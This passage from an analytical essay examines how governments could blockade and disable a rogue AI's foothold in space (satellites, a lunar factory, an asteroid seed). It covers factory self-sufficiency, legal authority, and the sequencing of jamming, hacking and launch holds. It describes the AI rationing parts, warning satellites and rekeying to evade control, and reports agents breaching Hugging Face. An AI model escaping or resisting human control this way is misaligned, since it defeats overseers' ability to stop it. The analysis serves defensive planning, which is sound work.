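The plan by Metzger and colleagues, first published in 2013, starts much smaller. Its first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. These machines would turn 20 kg of soil an hour into 4 kg of parts. Their first alloys would be poor, so the machines built from them would be 2.5 times as heavy as the originals. Later generations would improve until the industry could make everything itself.

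Imports would shrink with each generation. At first the factory would receive complete electronics boxes. Later it would make its own circuit boards and import only the chips. Finally it would build lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and make the chips too. The process would take about 20 years. In the cheaper version, 12 tonnes of equipment landed from Earth would grow into an industry of 156 tonnes, while in the faster one 41 tonnes would grow to 40,000.

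These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Metzger and colleagues assumed that the machines would have sunlight 70% of the time, as on a good polar ridge. At 40%, growth fell by more than a factor of ten. They also assumed printers that make 0.5 kg of parts an hour, although commercial models at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the commercial speed, a generation could take up to ten years instead of two. If the robots worked at a third of the assumed speed, the landed mass would rise to about 83 tonnes, unless the schedule stretched by another six to eight years.

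Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, more cautiously estimated that self-sufficiency would take two to four decades. He warned that the earlier model might be far too simple if hardware failed with nobody there to repair it. He also wrote that the 1980 factory had only 80% closure, whereas Freitas and Gilbreath calculated 90% or more. Their figure may be higher because it covers only elements, while a real factory would also lack some tools.

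### What engineers have tested

Practical work has covered only the first steps. Metzger and colleagues wrote that NASA had field-tested only basic oxygen production, which uses hydrogen or carbon to pull oxygen out of hot soil. They and their collaborators tested such plants in 2008 and 2010 on Mauna Kea, a Hawaiian volcano where the ground stood in for the Moon's. Engineers had also tested lunar excavators. For metals and solar cells, the plan relied mostly on processes that researchers had described or were still developing.

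These studies use real lunar soil mainly as a source of chemical data. Freitas and Gilbreath used published analyses of soil from the dark plains, but Case B is at the south pole, where the ground has less iron and more aluminium. A factory designed for one site might have lower closure at the other. However, ice at the pole contains the hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen that plastics need and dry soil lacks.

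In May 2026 Sonntag was still urging the US government to help companies deploy excavators, ice-extraction plants and refineries on the Moon. No public test has shown a machine digging up soil and making another machine like itself from it, which a foothold would have to do to grow.

### Chips as the last import

Advanced chips are the import most likely to remain once a foothold can make everything else. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, the lunar industry doesn't make them until its fifth generation. Before that, it has to build 80 tonnes of construction equipment, almost the mass of the whole factory in Case B, to put up dust-free laboratories for the chip-making machines. Chip plants also use fluorine compounds to etch silicon, and fluorine is one of the halogens that the Moon lacks.

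One counterargument is that chips weigh very little. Electronics make up about 390 kg, or 5%, of the 7.7-tonne first set of equipment. A factory that made everything else would have 95% closure, meaning it could produce 95% of its equipment by mass. Making 90% of the electronics too would raise closure to 99.5%, and making 99% of them would raise it to 99.95%. The factory would then need only half a kilogram of imports for each tonne of new equipment, so a small stockpile would last a long time.

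Cruder chips made on the Moon might also be good enough, since an excavator or a pump needs only a simple controller. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to have fewer transistors than chips from Earth but to work well enough for local machines.

Running the AI itself on locally made chips is harder. If each generation of chips improves computing per watt fivefold, the low end of Forethought's range, local chips four generations behind would need 625 times as much power for the same work, so replacing a 100 kW rack would take about 62 MW. Solar cells with 10% efficiency would have to cover nearly half a square kilometre to supply it. A 100-tonne factory could not come close to building that, but one of several thousand tonnes probably could, because it could make solar panels itself. The AI could then run without imported chips, but the power supply would take years to build.

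Metzger and colleagues found that a space industry that couldn't make its own chips would need exponentially more of them as it grew, until even these lightweight parts became too expensive to launch. A blockaded foothold would reach its limit sooner, when its stockpile of chips ran out.

### How far a stockpile goes

If a foothold has a stock S of imported parts and closure c, each tonne of new equipment uses up (1 − c) tonnes of the stock. After humans cut it off, it can still build:

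new equipment = S / (1 − c)

The table shows this for a factory of 100 tonnes with 10 tonnes of imported parts in store.

| Closure | New equipment from 10 t of parts | Times a 100 t factory could double |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 t | 1.0 |
| 96% | 250 t | 1.8 |
| 99.5% | 2,000 t | 4.4 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 t | 6.7 |

Raising the share of the factory made in space from 96% to 99.9% would let the same stockpile of parts from Earth support 40 times as much growth. At 96%, the factory would stop growing at 350 tonnes, while at 99.9% it would pass 10,000 tonnes.

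The formula gives an amount but not how long it would take to reach it. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, the first set of machines could print its own mass in about four months with fast printers and plenty of sunlight. With slow printers, sunlight 40% of the time and parts 2.5 times as heavy, this would take about seven years.

Replacing worn-out machines also uses up the stock of parts from Earth. If equipment lasts ten years and the factory doubles every year, about an eighth of what it builds replaces old machines. At 96% closure, the factory would reach about 320 tonnes by the time the stock ran out after 20 months. If it doubled only every seven years, half of its output would go to replacements, and it would reach about 225 tonnes by the time the stock ran out after eight years.

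An AI that knew it was cut off would probably not use its stock this way. It could keep the factory at 100 tonnes, replace machines as they wore out and work on making the missing parts itself. Replacing 10 tonnes of machines a year would use 0.4 tonnes of imported parts, so the stock would last 25 years. New chips for the AI's own rack would add only about 45 kg a year at the 9% failure rate that Forethought assumes. Metzger and colleagues' cheaper version similarly slows production to keep the industry near 100 tonnes until it can make everything.

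The model also treats all imported parts as interchangeable, but a factory with plenty of bearings and no motor controllers would stop just as if its whole stock were gone. The AI would have to predict years in advance which parts would fail, though it could stretch its stock by taking parts from broken machines. Its closure would probably also rise as it learned to make more parts. The real figures could therefore be higher or lower than those in the table.

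### When the blockade leaks

If the blockade leaked, the factory would have a steady supply of parts instead of a fixed stock. With 20 tonnes of parts getting through each year, a factory with 96% closure could build 500 tonnes of equipment a year. Its growth would be slower than exponential. If its machines lasted ten years, it would stop growing at about 5,000 tonnes, 50 times its original size, because all its output would then go to replacements.

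A 20-tonne leak through the blockade would be hard to hide. Metzger and colleagues use the rule that landing one tonne near the lunar poles takes about four tonnes in low Earth orbit. Landing 20 tonnes would therefore require 80 tonnes in orbit, about 3% of all the mass the world launched in 2025.

As closure improves, however, much smaller shipments past the blockade become dangerous. To keep a factory from building more than 100 tonnes a year, humans could let through at most 4 tonnes of parts a year at 96% closure, but only 100 kg at 99.9%. One small craft could carry 100 kg, and sensors might lose track of it on its way to the Moon.

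### Decades or years

A blockade works only until the foothold can make everything it needs. Published estimates of how long this takes range from about 20 to 40 years, and the field's history suggests they may be optimistic. According to *Advanced automation for space missions*, a journal article about NASA's 1980 study, the study group asked what engineers would have to develop to make such missions feasible by 2000. About 25 years after that date, the excavators and refineries are still not on the Moon.

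The wait could be shorter because these estimates assume human engineers, limited budgets and robots with little intelligence. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, people on Earth operate the robots at first. By the end, the robots need to learn from experience about as well as a mouse, which Metzger and colleagues expected to be possible by 2030. A rogue AI that could run a lunar factory would not have to wait for such robots or pay operators. It could also redesign the machines around the elements the Moon has. Designing for the 18-element recipe instead of the 84-element one would cut the soil needed by a factor of 66.

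To grow without supplies from Earth, a foothold in space would have to make its own parts and materials as well as automate assembly. Metzger quotes a description of a Japanese plant where robots built about 50 other robots per 24-hour shift and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. But trucks still brought that plant its motors, chips and steel.

Better engineering would not speed up everything. Printers lay down material at a limited rate, crystals take time to grow, and the AI would have to run a chip process to find out whether it works. The AI could do some of this testing on Earth before it left, so those years of development would pass before anyone knew there was a foothold to blockade.

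An AI that could land a 100-tonne factory against human opposition would be a better engineer than the studies assumed, so 40 years seems too long. Three years would require getting a chip plant to work almost on the first attempt, with a few robots and no suppliers, and nothing built so far suggests that this is possible. Ten to twenty years seems more likely, but that is a guess.

### How long Case B stays exposed

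In Case B, the exposure window closes when the parts in store would last until the factory can make everything itself. The table assumes that the AI holds the factory at 100 tonnes, starts with 96% closure and replaces its machines every ten years. Normal shipments keep the stock constant until the blockade begins.

| Years from landing to full closure | Window with 1 t of parts in store | With 4 t | With 10 t |
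|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (fast) | 6 months | None | None |
| 10 | 7.5 years | None | None |
| 20 | 17.5 years | 10 years | None |
| 40 (slow) | 37.5 years | 30 years | 15 years |

"None" means the blockade would come too late even if it began the day the factory landed. The size of the parts stock matters as much as the AI's speed. With one tonne of parts in stock, Case B would stay exposed for most of its development on any schedule of ten years or longer. With ten tonnes, it would be exposed only on the slowest schedule.

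The table probably overstates how long the AI's imported parts would last, because it ignores those needed to build a chip plant. If the factory had to make the 80 tonnes of construction equipment in Metzger and colleagues' plan at 96% closure, it would use 3.2 tonnes of imported parts, or eight years' supply. The ten-tonne stock would then run out after 17 years instead of 25, leaving a window of 3 years on the 20-year schedule and 23 years on the 40-year one.

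As a separate check on these figures, the cheaper version of the plan has Earth land 12 tonnes in all, including 7.7 tonnes for the first set of machines. The industry therefore needs only about 4.3 tonnes of further imports to become self-sufficient. If those imports went up with the first shipment, the industry in this model would still become self-sufficient under a blockade that began the next day. The model leaves out most breakdowns, so the real figure would be higher, but even three times as much would fit easily on one large lander.

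Humans would gain more by limiting the first cargo than by stopping later ones. An ordinary lunar base run by a company or a space agency could be a danger if it kept years of spare parts on site. Those parts would protect the base against a failed launch, but an AI that took over the base could use them too. Smaller stocks and frequent deliveries would keep the base vulnerable to a blockade for longer, but would also make it less reliable.

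### Case C after it leaves Earth

If the seed factory on an asteroid had the same mass, closure and stock as Case B, it could replace its worn-out machines for 25 years. That would be long enough if it became self-sufficient in 20 years, but if it took 40 years, it would run out of parts 15 years too early, whatever humans did. Because it would receive no later shipments, humans could cut off its supplies only before launch, under both slow and fast assumptions.

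An asteroid may also be a harder place to start. In the plan by Metzger and colleagues, industry moves there only after it has matured on the Moon, where factories build a 72-tonne seed to send. They say the asteroid belt as a whole has everything an industry needs, but they expect robots to trade materials between parts of the solar system. A single metal-rich asteroid may have almost no water or carbon, which the factory would need for plastics and many chemical processes. In Case C, the AI would have to pick the right asteroid and reach it with the right parts, because no second delivery could correct a mistake.

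### Growth after the window closes

A foothold that no longer needs Earth would still be small. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, the lunar industry uses about 10¹⁵ joules a year in its fifth generation, an average of 32 MW. The United States uses about 100,000 times as much. If the industry's energy use tripled every year, it would overtake that of the United States in 11 years and reach about a million times US use 12 years later.

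The assumed growth rate, tripling every year, is fast, since it means doubling about every eight months. If the foothold doubled every two years instead, it would need about 33 years to match American energy use. During that time humans could still jam it, try to hack it or attack its power supply, but a blockade would no longer slow its growth.

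## Who could order these measures, and in what sequence

Governments lose part of the exposure window each day they argue over who may act. The law gives a government broad powers over satellites on its own register and few over anyone else's. It was also written on the assumption that people control every spacecraft, so no treaty has a rule for one controlled by a rogue AI.

### Whose satellite it is

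Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. Under Article VIII, the state that has a spacecraft on its register keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and its owner still owns it.

A rogue AI that seized the satellites in Case A would therefore gain no legal rights over them. If the United States had registered them, American officials could order SpaceX to shut them down, or jam or hack them, without needing another government's permission to act on them. They would have reason to hurry, because Article VII makes the launching state liable if a satellite damages another country's property.

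Case B fits the treaty less well, because the jurisdiction rule covers objects launched into space. The factory's original machines would stay on a state's register, but it is unclear who would have jurisdiction over a machine that the factory built from lunar soil, since that machine was never launched. In Case C, someone might launch the seed factory without registering it. The country it left from would still be liable for damage, but no state would have clear authority to switch it off.

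Under Article IV, the treaty also reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this would forbid landing a robot to disconnect the factory's solar panels. Article XII opens every lunar installation to representatives of other states that offer the same access, but they must give reasonable notice of a visit, which would warn the AI.

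A state that hacks satellites on another country's register, or turns their panels away from the Sun, overrides that country's control. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to consult others before doing anything in space that could cause harmful interference with their peaceful activities, but it sets no deadline for these talks and gives the other country no veto. The easiest legal route is to get the registering state's consent, which makes a foreign satellite almost as easy to act on as one's own.

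### Radio law and the Security Council

Article 45 of the constitution of the ITU, the UN's radio agency, bans harmful interference. The constitution defines this as interference that endangers safety services, or that seriously degrades or repeatedly interrupts a radio service operating under the ITU's rules. A government could argue that a satellite breaking those rules under an AI's control had lost this protection. But jamming the satellite might also disrupt lawful services on the same frequencies, and the owners of those services could complain.

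Armed forces have an exception under Article 48, which leaves states "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", although these must still avoid harmful interference as far as possible. According to Kratos' *Article 48 of the ITU Constitution*, some governments have invoked it to end inquiries into interference that really came from commercial broadcasts. In July 2022 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board concluded that states can't use the article to cover installations with mixed military and civilian use. An army could therefore claim the exception more easily for its own jammers than for a commercial ground station it had borrowed.

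The ban would not quickly stop a determined government. The ITU expects the countries concerned to settle interference between themselves with "the utmost goodwill", and either can ask the ITU for help if that fails. The ITU constitution also gives a government a simpler power over links on its own territory. It may cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security, or suspend international services if it immediately notifies the other members.

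To blockade a foothold, a government can ground its own rockets under its own law, but it would need authority under international law to stop another country's launches by force. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council can decide that something threatens the peace and then order countries to interrupt trade and radio communication. If that is not enough, it can authorise military action, including a blockade. The Charter mentions air, sea and land forces but not forces in space, so it isn't obvious that the Council could authorise a spacecraft to disable a foothold.

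The UN Security Council would be least useful against the largest launching states, where a blockade would matter most. The United States, China and Russia launched about 98% of the world's payload mass in the first nine months of 2026, and each can veto a resolution. The Council could act against a small launching state, or confirm a blockade that the three had already agreed on.

Without the Council's authorisation, a state could claim self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs" and does not specify who the attacker must be. The claim would be weak if the foothold had only stopped obeying its owner, which is the stage at which a blockade would work best.

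| Measure | Against a state's own satellite or launch | Against another state's |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Allowed if it spares other users | Banned, with an exception for military installations |
| Cyber attack or cutting power | Allowed under its own jurisdiction | Needs consent or a claim of self-defence |
| Stopping launches | A licensing decision | Needs consent, the Security Council or a claim of self-defence |

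### Measures that get in one another's way

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a two-step response to an AI that has escaped human control. Responders first contain it by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as networks and electricity. They then neutralise it before lifting the restrictions, because dormant copies could otherwise start up again.

That order partly fails in space, because jamming contains a foothold but also blocks the radio link that a shutdown command or an intruder has to use. Jamming the downlink near a ground station also prevents operators there from receiving telemetry, so they could not tell whether a command had worked. The jammers could leave a few minutes or frequencies free for the humans' commands, but the AI's helpers could use the same gaps if they found them. If humans have a working way into the software, they should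 use it before they jam.

Humans may get only one chance to exploit a flaw, because an on-board AI could repair it within minutes. Suppose Case A's 300 satellites are evenly spaced in one ring. A station close to a pole could reach them all in a single 96-minute orbit, with another satellite coming into range about every 19 seconds. But once the AI noticed the first intrusion, it could warn the other satellites by laser. To reach all 300 at once, humans would need at least 12 stations spaced around the Earth beneath the ring, each transmitting to 25 satellites. Some stations would probably have to be on ships.

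An open blockade also warns the AI. The factory in Case B could ration its imported parts, and the AI in Case A could change its keys before anyone tried to break in. A short delay would be less obvious, because rockets often launch late. A government could hold the few flights that carried AI chips for a week or two and blame a technical fault. But it would be deceiving the companies and allies it later needed to believe its warning about the AI.

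A halt on all launches would also ground the humans' own spacecraft, including jammers and any craft meant to turn a satellite's panels away from the Sun. Cutting a satellite's power could help humans break into it. Galaxy 15 began accepting its owner's commands again after its battery ran out, so humans might send their commands just as a satellite restarted. Any jammers would have to be off at that moment.

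### An order for each case

A sensible order would put quiet measures before visible ones, cyber attack before jamming, and permanent damage last. Nobody has tested such a sequence, and the times in the table are rough guesses.

| Time after the alarm | Case A, 300 satellites | Case B, lunar factory | Case C, asteroid seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | Quietly hold launches of AI satellites | Quietly hold lunar cargo and track any in flight | Stop the launch |
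| First days | Attack all satellites at once through their software | Send shutdown commands | If it has launched, send shutdown commands |
| First weeks | Announce the blockade and jam known contacts | Announce the blockade and cut power at nightfall, if the site has a long night | Nothing more that is likely to work |
| Months to years | Turn panels away from the Sun and keep up the blockade | Keep up the blockade until the parts run out | Watch for radio contact |

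In Case A, holding launches comes first because a single Starship load could replace a year's chip failures. Jamming known contacts could start within days, but the worldwide network of at least 59 sites would take much longer unless it already existed. Turning the panels on all 300 satellites would take one spacecraft almost six years if it could do one satellite a week, and ten spacecraft about seven months.

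In Case B, stopping the cargo is more urgent than any other step. At 96% closure, each tonne of parts that gets through would support the factory for another two and a half years, whereas taking a month to check the alarm loses only that month. The attack on the power supply can wait for sunset, which is never more than a month away at most sites.

Case C does not allow for a sequence of measures. Before launch, police or a licensing agency could stop the seed factory. After launch, humans could still try the manufacturer's shutdown commands, preferably at once, because a signal becomes a hundred times weaker each time the distance grows tenfold.

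### False alarms and wrong culprits

A satellite might stop responding because of a fault, as Galaxy 15 did, or because another state had hacked it, so humans would have to decide what to do before they knew the cause.

Holding AI cargo is easy to justify on weak evidence because it is cheap and reversible. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, C the cost of acting on a false one and L the loss from ignoring a real one, acting is worthwhile when:

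p > C / (C + L)

If ignoring a real alarm would do 99 times as much harm as a needless hold, a 1% chance that the alarm is real justifies a hold. If the two would do equal harm, humans would need to think the alarm more likely real than false. Ruining a satellite's panels with a laser does far more harm than a hold if the alarm is false, so it needs much stronger evidence.

AI companies already use a default of this kind. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that when OpenAI's monitoring system flags a dangerous agent, staff must pause its activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI adopted new procedures after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before that breach.

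Missed alarms may be the bigger problem. Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught eight every time and missed twenty every time, Axios reports. Repeating the check would help with the other twelve but not with those twenty. The attacks were designed to be hard to spot, as a rogue AI's would be.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has tested how officials might respond when they don't know who is attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned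 that AI agents beyond anyone's control were responsible and were spreading around the world.

The players mainly discussed who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted an assertive response that might include military moves around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible. Smith and colleagues also report that many players thought an effective response to such a widespread AI might be nearly impossible.

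The exercise shows what a small group of mostly American policy people would worry about. It doesn't show what would work, and its scenario had no satellites. But attribution would matter at least as much in space, because a blockade depends on both China and the United States. If Washington mistook a rogue AI's actions for a Chinese attack, it could lose the partner it most needed for the blockade.

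Players also looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. Against a foothold in space, these would include holding AI cargo, securing command keys and tracking every satellite that carries AI chips. A government could start all of them within hours, while the investigation continued.

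### If the AI also has copies on Earth

The sequences above assume that the AI exists only in space. A copy on Earth could hack the jammers, bribe someone to smuggle chips or persuade a government to end the blockade. It could also build another foothold.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2025), examined three ways to fight an AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer chose options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone, and left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

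The most extreme option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Near its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, but a windowless metal building would weaken the field about tenfold. A single explosion would expose only about 100,000 km² to a near-peak field. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers might mistake the first for an attack. The pulse could also damage the ground stations and jammers that humans would need against the foothold.

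Humans could also shut down the internet. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. Without these servers, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. To attack the system that routes traffic between networks, humans would need control of most of the world's largest network operators. They could also disconnect undersea cables and the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, which would probably disrupt most traffic. None of this would remove the AI, and humans would have to search for it without the internet.

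Vermeer suggests starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the nuclear option as a last resort. He thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two, though they are still speculative. One version would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, while another would find and delete the rogue AI. Humans could give these tools whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But a tool independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might also escape control.

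His doubts become stronger if the AI also has a foothold in space. He lists satellite links among the routes that would survive if humans cut the undersea cables, and a foothold could provide such links. It could also store a copy of the AI beyond the reach of any tool on the ground and, over a fast link, send that copy back to Earth in about a day. Wiping every computer on the ground would therefore not be enough while such a link still worked.

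Removing the copies on Earth should still come before wearing down the foothold, because surviving copies could help break the blockade by getting new hardware launched. Gruetzemacher's warning about dormant copies implies that humans would have to keep launches on hold and suppress the radio links throughout.

### Threatening sabotage in advance

Governments might prevent some of this by threatening one another's AI projects before any AI escaped. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and compare it to nuclear deterrence. A state that raced to build an AI far beyond human ability would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because the state might succeed or might lose control of the AI. Its rivals would start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres if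 those failed.

In space, the threat might discourage a state from launching large AI constellations that it couldn't reliably switch off. It would influence governments and companies rather than act directly on a rogue AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would spare civilians. Orbital data centres would be far from cities, but a physical attack on one could create debris that endangered everyone's satellites. Rivals would therefore have more reason to rely on non-destructive measures.

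Critics doubt that the threat would be stable. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor. It also questions whether sabotage could stop a project, and calls the calculation volatile because the stakes are so high. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states can't reliably see one another's progress. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call such threats "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since a bid for total dominance is itself coercive.

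The monitoring objection is weaker for hardware in orbit than for software on the ground. Rivals could agree on a limit and count the satellites, because they can track launches and large AI satellites are hard to disguise. They still couldn't tell which model the chips were running or whether its owner controlled it.

Covert sabotage would also make attribution harder. If states regularly disrupted one another's AI satellites in secret, operators would find it harder to recognise the first signs of a rogue AI. Hendrycks and colleagues do see an advantage in attacks that leave few traces of intrusion, because these cause less diplomatic trouble.

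### Emergency plans in late 2026

Planning for an AI that has already escaped is new. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments had no common framework for such events and that companies' safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for an emergency response. In May 2026, Gruetzemacher listed several proposed frameworks, from RAND, Apollo Research and others, but most of the directly relevant work was less than a year old.

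His own framework sorts responses into three levels of severity. The lowest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The middle level includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, and the highest includes shutting down electricity supplies and factories despite catastrophic harm to people. He lists five things an escaped AI would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. Satellites and spaceports are not listed separately, so a planner who followed the framework could easily overlook a foothold in space.

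Gruetzemacher thinks governments could install automatic circuit breakers now, like those that halt trading on stock markets, with little political difficulty. He means them mainly for accidents in which no AI is deliberately resisting. He also recommends preparing society for drastic measures, such as by protecting food supplies, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know society can survive it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of either racing to build advanced AI or slowing its development.

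Companies have focused on stopping their own agents. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a switch that blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. Such a switch would work against an AI in orbit only while the AI needed those credentials.

A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would suit a foothold better. It describes AI chips that run only with a valid licence. If chips in orbit needed regular licence renewals, humans could stop them by refusing to renew, without having to get a command past the AI. Early versions exist, but Axios reports that they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to build the technology into all such chips. The AI in Case B would be subject to the licence until it could make its own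 chips.
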